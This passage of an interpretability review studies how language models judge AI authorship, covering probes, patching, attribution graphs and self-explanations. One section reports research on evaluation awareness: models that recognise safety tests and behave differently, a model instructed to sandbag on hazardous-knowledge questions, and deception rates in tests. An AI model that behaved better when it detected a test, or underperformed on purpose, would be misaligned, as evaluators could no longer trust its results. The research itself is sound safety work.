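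Post-training made these judgements worse on average, though not in every model. On the same prompt, it lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model at chance, that would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to 41%. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but d′ fell under all three in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus.

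Laubrock also regressed the chat judgements on 34 properties of the text. In four of the six post-trained models, the fitted weights were largely opposite to the valid ones (a matching index $G$ between −0.49 and −0.61). Long words and adjectives tended to raise the log-odds of "AI", although the students used more of both than the AI did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate.

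Post-training also changed how the models responded to a statement in the prompt about the share of AI-written texts. Under Bayes' rule, raising this share from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds for every text. The base models' log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40. Those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, so one sentence in the prompt can outweigh dozens of weak cues.

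### Where post-training changed the answers

Laubrock traced the decline on the textbook summaries in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers had released intermediate versions. In both, the decline appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. The table shows the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers.

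| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers were enough to restore or remove the base model's ability. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the decline, and the first 16 base layers were enough to undo it. If post-training had changed only the final step, the upper layers would have determined the outcome. However, both Apertus hybrids fall outside the range of the two original versions, so stitching itself affects the results. It shows which weights can produce the difference, but not where the model calculates it.

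Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the internal states at chosen positions with those from the other version. In the fine-tuned Apertus model, patching in the base model's layer 16 states for the text had almost no effect. Patching in its states for the words after the text, which contained the question and the cue to answer, raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. The reverse exchange lowered the base model's d′ from 0.43 to −0.42, and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

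Halfway through the network, the difference was in the positions that take up information from the text. This supports the idea that post-training mainly changed the readout. But in the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own states carried roughly a quarter to a half of the difference, so the encoding also changed somewhat.

### Negated statements

Laubrock's German texts are confidential or under copyright, so for a test that others can repeat, the study used public sets of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true from the false negated statements perfectly in all six base models, with the maximum d′ of 4.54. The answers of two base models were far less accurate, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. On these statements, supervised fine-tuning improved the answers, raising d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus.

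From the middle layers onwards, the positions after the statement again carried the change. In earlier layers, OLMo 2 differed from the pattern for authorship. At layer 12, the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair to the base model. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, as well as how it uses that encoding.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the two judgements moved in opposite directions. Laubrock searched 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. A sample of the Apertus data showed the same contrast. Another public test, on fake hotel reviews, was less conclusive. Probes reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the models' answers stayed between 0 and 0.9, and post-training had no consistent effect.

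### Two thousand labelled examples

To test whether training data can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Four of the five conditions also included about 2,000 judgements of German news texts. In three of these, the judgements were about authorship, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts are AI-written. In the fourth, they were about the text's topic. The table gives d′ for the authorship answers.

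| Added judgements | New news texts | Newspaper | Textbook | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook prose, including texts from AI models that had not written any of the training examples, but it made the answers on the chats worse than chance. Probes could still decode the authorship of the chats about as well as before, so the model hadn't lost the information.

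Laubrock then took a probe for news authorship from the original base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or characters in the same news texts correlated less strongly, at 0.32 and 0.43. The training had apparently taught the model to use cues it already represented, even where those cues were misleading.

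The experiment shows that a small amount of training can set the direction of a judgement. It does not explain the average fall of 0.34, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official version of OLMo 2.

### Why the largest models do better

Laubrock's small models failed at a task on which the best frontier models are now right more than 90% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the material, since a 25-word imitation of a group chat message gives a judge much less evidence than a full document. But larger models also did better on the same chats. In pilot work, four commercial models judged the messages and rated their confidence. The AUROC of these ratings was 0.20 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt. The larger models ranked the messages better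 but set the threshold badly, and none of the four called more than 16% of the AI messages "AI".

The small models probably didn't fail for lack of information, because word frequencies alone would have been enough. It is more plausible that larger models are better at using the information they represent. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the probe's AUROC rose only from 0.96 to 0.99 between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, while the AUROC of the log-odds rose from 0.89 to 0.98, so the larger model mainly made better use of information that even the smallest one represented.

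Size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4, almost certainly far larger than any of Laubrock's models, performed at chance in the n8programs test until the prompt included labelled examples. Sixteen examples also helped most of Laubrock's models, though the post-trained versions remained worse than their base models in all five comparisons. Part of frontier models' accuracy may therefore come from having more AI prose in their training data. None of these studies probed a frontier model, so the evidence cannot separate the effects of size, newer data and different post-training.

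### Probes for "this is a test"

The dispute over whether models recognise safety tests shows how a probe can measure the wrong property. Test results will be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, so researchers have looked for this recognition in models' internal states.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from ordinary use. Their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. It also classified most prompts in three of four deception tests as test-like. A workshop abstract of the study, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, concludes that such probes "generalise across real-world testing and deployment prompts". But benchmark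 questions usually look different from users' messages, and the researchers noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format with a 2×2 design. The prompts came from either tests or ordinary use, and had either a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, or a free one. For ordinary use in benchmark format, an AI model rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user messages of similar length. Another, the paired probe, was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as tests.

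| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, free format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language didn't explain the probe's results.

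Devbunova did not test the 2025 probe, which came from a larger model and different training prompts. The result still undermines the claim that such probes generalise, because the datasets used to support that claim also mixed purpose with format. The paired probe's success is uncertain too. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, and the free-format "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, so the probe may have learned to recognise each source.

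Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a probe on 16 pairs of prompts that contrast talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. This is better evidence of a distinction between tests and ordinary use, but their final comparison was again between a benchmark and real user messages, so format could have contributed. The probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in most models it was no higher than for random directions.

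Other work already depends on such probes. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* uses one to score the realism of test prompts, then rewrites the prompts to look more like ordinary use. The tested models' deception fell by about 25% after the rewriting. The models clearly responded to the new wording, but if the probe mostly detects format, its score can't show that they responded because they no longer recognised a test.

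### Controls for a probe

Retraining a probe on shuffled labels shows whether it can succeed by memorising examples. Laubrock shuffled labels among texts derived from the same original, and the AUROC dropped to 0.50. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a related measure, selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with arbitrary labels. The shuffling should preserve any confound the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it to answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still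 beat their controls.

Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text shows whether the probe adds anything. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a baseline classifier on short character sequences, using the same training and test texts as the probe. Such baselines can be hard to beat. When Villuri and colleagues probed for the correctness of freely written answers, ten simple features of the answer's text did at least as well as the probes.

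The test texts should come from authors, topics and AI models that the probe has not seen. Formats should also match, which for authorship means comparing human and AI essays of the same length, layout and subject. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) did this for moral judgements by using the same morally loaded verb in both halves of every pair, so that the probe could not rely on the verb. Researchers should choose the layer using training data alone. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset that gave the AUROC of 0.816, which probably inflated the result slightly.

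A probe may find nothing because it was trained on too few examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates when a signal is strong enough for a probe to detect, and thus when a failure is informative.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the direction the probe found. To show that, researchers have to intervene, for example by adding the direction to the residual stream (steering) and measuring how the output changes. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering towards "test" did make the models more likely to mention being tested, although the probe's score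 had barely predicted whether they would mention it.

A large enough push in any direction can change an answer, so steering needs controls too. Laubrock compared the authorship direction with 100 control directions in 17 combinations of model, corpus and layer. The authorship direction had a clearly larger effect than the controls in only six, and in all six, steering towards "AI" made the model favour "human". This matches the below-chance answers, but it isn't independent evidence, because Laubrock took the direction from the position where the model forms its answer. The direction therefore already reflected how the answers differed between AI and human texts. Steering the text's own positions in an earlier layer would be a more independent test, which Laubrock left for future work.

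## Tracing the judgement through the model's components

Steering can show that a direction in the residual stream affects the verdict, but not which parts of the model produce that direction or respond to it. The main parts are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each reads from the residual stream and adds its output back, so any component can influence any later one (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). A circuit is a small subset of the connections between components that produces a particular behaviour.

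### Activation patching

Input attribution might show that a stock phrase raised the log-odds of "AI". To find out which components carried that effect, a researcher can run the model on the essay and on a version with the phrase replaced. The researcher then runs the original essay again, but swaps in one attention head's output from the second version. The change in the log-odds measures how much of the phrase's effect went through that head. If $a$ is the head's output on the original essay, $\delta$ is the difference between its two outputs and $M$ is the model score, the effect is

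$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

Laubrock used activation patching to locate where in the model fine-tuning had changed answers about authorship. The method needs a separate run for every component tested. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so testing each one at each position of a 1,000-token essay would take about a million runs.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients, which a single backward pass through the model provides:

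$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate over the whole distance $\delta$. This fails when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, where it barely responds to small changes in the attention score. Suppose a head's attention score for a word is 4, which gives a weight of 0.98 on a sigmoid curve, and patching lowers the score to −2. The weight falls by 0.86, but the gradient predicts only 0.11. *AtP* (2024) found many components that attribution patching had missed for this reason. To fix this, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

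The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated effects with those from activation patching and found that the two were weakly related (R² of 0.27) and that the estimates were about twice the true effects.

Two papers propose corrections to attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that most of the error comes from the curvature of the score and can be estimated with one extra calculation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. Each component's error was similar across prompts, so a few exact measurements can correct the remaining estimates. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still lists whether the approximation is adequate as an open problem.

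This error may be smaller for weak cues than for strong ones. The curvature term depends on the square of $\delta$, so halving the change quarters the error. Researchers then face the greater difficulty of deciding which of thousands of small effects to keep.

### From a replacement model to a graph

A single attention head or MLP does many unrelated jobs, so knowing that one of them mattered explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic divide the MLPs' work among sparse features. These are learned units that are inactive on most tokens and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a disease. The method has six steps:

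1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation with few active features.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. In a small 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
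3. For the prompt under study, add the transcoder's errors back as constants, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. This local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly.
4. Draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs.
5. Prune the graph to its most influential nodes and edges.
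6. Group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by the weight of the connection:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active only if this total passes a threshold. Each feature therefore computes its own small additive judgement and applies a cut-off.

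Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by first ignoring the signs of the edges and rescaling each node's inputs to add up to 1. They then sum the influence of all paths to the output, as CAGE does for written reasoning. By default, they keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

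### A diagnosis from several findings

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

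The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active. In the graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms jointly activated them. Pregnancy had by far the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing diagnosis, were also active.

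To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the competing diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model reached its answer through an internal diagnosis. It doesn't confirm how much each finding contributed to that diagnosis, because the researchers intervened after the model had combined the findings.

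The threshold can make weak findings matter more than their edges indicate. Suppose pregnancy adds 3 to a diagnosis feature's input, blood pressure adds 2, three other findings add 0.5 each, and the threshold is 5.2. The total is 6.5. Removing one or two of the weak findings leaves the feature active, but removing all three lowers the total to 5 and switches it off.

A case with less typical symptoms was harder to explain. A man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and slightly swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Swollen ankles and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as expected. But features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, also supported the answer, and each listed symptom contributed only weakly to them. The researchers could not tell from the graph how the model had arrived at that diagnosis. They added that the model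 seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An authorship verdict could resemble either medical case. If the model has a feature for AI-sounding prose that combines the evidence, a graph might show it clearly. If many features each influence the verdict a little, the graph will be much harder to read.

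### What pruning removes

The 80% rule limits how much influence a graph can lose, but it ignores whether that influence is positive or negative. Suppose 42 features feed directly into the log-odds of "AI", which would be zero without them.

| Features | Number | Effect of each | Total effect | Share of influence | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, towards "AI" | 2 | +2 | +4 | 42% | Kept |
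| Strong, towards "human" | 2 | −1.8 | −3.6 | 38% | Kept |
| Weak, towards "AI" | 38 | +0.05 | +1.9 | 20% | Removed |

With all the features, the log-odds are 2.3, which is a probability of 91%. With only the four that remain after pruning, the log-odds are 0.4, or 60%. Pruning kept 80% of the influence but only 17% of the net evidence, because the strong features it kept nearly cancel out, while the weak ones it removed all push in the same direction.

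Without such cancellation, the rule handles weak cues fairly well. If each of the forty equal cues from earlier sections had its own feature, the rule would keep 32 of them, and the probability of "AI" would fall only from 95% to 86%. But readers would then have 32 features to interpret and may well choose a stricter threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that the remaining features and tokens account for, weighted by each node's influence.

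| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The last 99 nodes raise completeness by only 0.04, so each one looks dispensable. The default graph omits them and 82 others, which together add 0.17. Larger graphs require heavier pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026) used the same default thresholds on an image generator. Its graphs for image features had a median of 1.4 million edges. Combining positions reduced this to about 273,000, and pruning then reduced it to about 16,000.

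In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a language model's computation is needed to reproduce its output. They ranked the connections in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by the size of the signal each carried. The top 0.1% were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. Beyond that, accuracy improved slowly as they added many small contributions, mostly from later layers. Uncertain predictions tended to need more connections, though the correlation was modest (0.22 on average).

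This supports the search for small circuits, at least when the question is which token the model will choose. But 0.1% would still be about half a million connections for a 1,000-token essay in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, which involves about 500 million by Kervadec and colleagues' way of counting. Their test passages averaged only 40 words, so the fraction may differ for essays. Signal size is also an imperfect guide to causal importance, so a better ranking might yield smaller circuits.

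### What the features miss

Some contributions never appear as features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph assigns the unreconstructed part to error nodes, one for each layer and token position, which show how much is missing but not what it represents.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, from transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The method activates at most 360 features per token, an average of ten per layer, and lets layers that are harder to imitate use more. A fixed ten per layer gave slightly worse results.

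| Measure | Ten per layer | Shared across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in MLP outputs left unexplained | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Completeness | 0.894 | 0.902 |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced to the prompt's tokens through features alone. Even with the better method, 38% of the influence involves error nodes. The completeness score is higher because it is calculated from each step separately, so a path with one unexplained step still counts in part.

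These losses are likely to affect weak cues more than strong ones. The transcoder keeps only the 360 features that would add the most to the MLP outputs, so the contribution of a feature that would add little becomes part of the error. Allowing more features reduces the error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of active features reduced the unexplained variance by about 9%, and doubling the number available at each layer reduced it by about 11%. If these trends continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 200 times as many active features or 76 times as many available ones.

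The graphs can also miss cues that consist of something missing, because they show only active features. If an essay has no typing errors, a feature for typing errors will be inactive and absent from the graph, even if its inactivity helped produce the verdict "AI". Ameisen and colleagues found some inactive features that mattered by comparing pairs of prompts, one of which activated them.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct.

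### Self-repair

Removing one component can make others change what they do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer partly compensated. If a head adds 1 to the log-odds and later components make up 0.7 when it is removed, a removal test will score the head at only 0.3.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with a name. Three heads raise the correct name's score, and two later heads normally lower it. When the researchers removed the first three, the later two had less to counteract, so they lowered the score less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation.

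Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families and of several sizes self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model compensates when a component is removed. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. One cause was the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream and so changes the effect of everything else in it. Because the amount of compensation varies, researchers can't correct removal scores by multiplying them all by the same factor.

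Removal tests on single sparse features are even less informative. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed transcoder features one at a time and found that most had no measurable effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B did, and the test could rank the rest only at random. Gradient-based methods built better circuits above those sizes. A version that also considered how features work together helped mainly in small circuits, and with 400 or more features it was no better than simpler gradient methods.

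An attribution graph is computed from a run in which nothing has been removed, so compensation doesn't hide any feature's contribution. But because the graph holds attention and normalisation fixed, it may overestimate how much removing a feature would change the output.

### Grouping features and testing the graph

Defenders of attribution graphs can reply that readers don't have to interpret hundreds of features one by one. If the 38 weak features in the pruning example all respond to stock phrases, they can form one supernode with an effect of 1.9. The graph would then have five nodes and need no pruning. But Ameisen and colleagues group features after pruning, when weak ones may already be gone.

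Several newer methods automate the grouping. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that receive similar inputs and have similar effects, and keeps features with opposite effects apart. This should work for 38 features that detect similar phrases. It might not combine features for hedging, rhythm and punctuation, which could all favour "AI" but respond to different things in the text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs GPT-5 mini to sort features into named groups and to put weak or isolated ones under "Ungrouped", so many weak cues could be lost at this stage. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested its groups only on questions that link two facts, which are unlikely to depend on dozens of cues.

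Pruning can also preserve more of the small contributions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes each pair of layers separately, with an option to keep enough edges in each to reach a set share of the total. An edge that is small in the whole graph can then be kept if it is large for its pair of layers. This doesn't help weak edges that share their layers with much stronger ones.

The other main defence is to treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features and measured the effect on later features. The effects agreed fairly well with the influence that the graphs predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs were less reliable over longer distances. When the researchers disturbed both the original model and the local replacement model, the changes were similar one layer later but diverged considerably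 over subsequent layers.

These experiments usually change whole supernodes, and often do more than switch them off. In the acronym example, one supernode contained a single feature, for saying a word with "A" in a certain position. Reversing its activation had only a minor effect on the answer, but a reversal five times as strong had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they often need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A successful strong intervention confirms what a group of features does, but it is a poor measure of how much the group contributed at its normal strength.

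Researchers could test the pruning by switching off all the pruned features together. In the example with 42 features, this would lower the log-odds from 2.3 to 0.4, showing that the pruned graph had left out most of the net evidence.

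## Asking the model which cues it used

The methods so far infer which cues a model used from its outputs or internal states, but a user can also ask a language model directly. The answer, called a self-explanation, can include cues that no attribution map could highlight, such as an even rhythm, a detached tone or the absence of typing errors. It can also describe how cues combine, for instance that a spelling mistake counted for little in an essay whose paragraphs were all the same length. Asking takes a single query and works on closed models.

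Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects that a model generates such an explanation in the same way as the verdict, so the explanation has no special authority about what caused the verdict. The objection is particularly relevant to authorship, because a model could list the well-known habits of chatbots from general knowledge, without using anything it had calculated about the essay.

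When a language model explains a verdict, it can draw through attention on the internal states at earlier positions, including those that led to the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, which is too strong as a general claim. Only experiments can show whether an explanation uses the information in those states.

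The same paper warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Desai and colleagues found an example when they tested prompts for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5,500 documents. The model judged separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation. Asking for structured reasoning before the verdict raised its accuracy on ideas from 92.0% to 96.6% overall, and from 84.2% to 94.8% on AI prose based on human ideas. Accuracy on prose hardly changed (88.8% and 88.5%).

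If the model gives its reasons before the verdict, they can influence it, but the user still doesn't know what in the essay led the model to write them. Reasons given after the verdict can't have influenced it and may only be justifications.

### Reported weights and real weights

The strongest evidence that self-explanations can be accurate comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chose between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor, and the options differed in five attributes. The agent always preferred the option with the higher score:

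$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ on a common scale, and $w_i$ is its weight, drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models were given 50 choices per agent but never the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute, much as in policy capturing. The estimated weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to consider further choices and report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

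| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

If the weights were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reports put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order 68% of the time, and a correlation of 0.74 would mean 77%. The true agreement may be a little higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

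Several controls support the result. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. They also couldn't have inferred them by rereading their choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights, so preferences from before the training don't explain the match either.

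For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for 50 agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They used the intended weights as the correct answers, not the weights each model had learned. Otherwise, a model might have improved just by learning to report the common-sense biases that its first training hadn't removed.

The benefit carried over to preferences the researchers had not set. For 100 new agents and new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were no longer random and common sense could account for part of these correlations. People's insight into their own weights is also partial, and the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

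They don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the model to choose low ceilings and to describe Macbeth as liking them. The reports would then be accurate even though they weren't based on whatever drives the model's choices. A cue that a model picked up from ordinary training text might influence its verdicts without making the model describe that influence.

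The task was also easier than explaining an authorship verdict. The prompt named all five attributes, most of them had substantial weights, and the rule was additive. A model explaining its verdict on an essay has to identify the cues itself, and there may be dozens of weak ones. The reports also described a general policy, but a student accused of using AI wants to know what mattered in one essay.

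### How frontier models explain authorship verdicts

In their tests, Desai and colleagues prompt the model to list every major feature that bears on its judgement. For each one, the model describes the feature in a sentence, labels it as pointing to a human or an AI, rates its strength as low, medium or high, quotes a passage from the text and explains why the passage matters. It then weighs the evidence in prose and names the decisive factors. Its verdict includes an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the share of the text that AI produced.

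In one published example, Claude Opus 5.5 assessed a human-written poem about a butterfly whose beauty makes it lonely. The model listed five observations about the poem's ideas. One was the butterfly's wish to become a caterpillar again, which the model rated as medium evidence of a human author. It named the reversal of the usual story and the quick, unexplained ending as the two decisive factors, and estimated the AI share of the ideas at 0.05.

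This format suits a multi-cue judgement better than a list of top features because it can include weak cues and cues that point in opposite directions. But every observation needs a quotation, so it is awkward to cite something missing from the text.

The researchers compared explanations of more than 2,800 documents to find out whether different models give the same reasons. Opus 5.5 matched the observations in each pair of explanations, and two people checked a sample of its work. The table gives the results for prose.

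| Models compared | Same verdict | Same evidence | Same reading of it | Same decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The two columns on shared evidence are F1 scores, which equal 1 when both explanations make exactly the same points. "Same reading" is the share of matched points that both models used as evidence in the same direction and for the same reason.

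The models agreed least about which evidence was decisive. Lower agreement is expected when a verdict rests on many cues of similar weight, because any choice of decisive factors is then somewhat arbitrary. Chance could also account for part of the scores of 0.63 to 0.68. If two models listed the same five observations, as many as in the butterfly example, and each picked two at random as decisive, their average score would be 0.4.

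Desai and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 119 prose features and 132 idea features from explanations by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The explanations cited hedging as a sign of AI prose and precise factual detail as a sign of human ideas, which matches earlier studies of AI writing. These matches are selected examples, and the researchers say that the catalogue describes the cues models cite, not how reliable those cues are.

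Agreement between models is weak evidence that their explanations are faithful, because models trained on similar text could share a stereotype of AI prose and repeat it whatever determined their verdicts. Agreement also seems to depend on which models are compared. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 233,000 verdicts with explanations from 15 models released between 2023 and 2026, and found significant inconsistencies in how the models applied cues. Coherence, for example, was associated with both "human" and "machine" verdicts. Its meaning might depend on other cues, as in a configural judgement, or the models might have mentioned it to support whichever answer they had chosen.

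### Changing every year to 2026

Changing a cue that the explanations cite is a more direct test. Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. Desai and colleagues changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and ran the models again. They also ran the unchanged documents twice to see how many verdicts would change by chance.

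| Model | Ideas: years changed | Ideas: rerun | Prose: years changed | Prose: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
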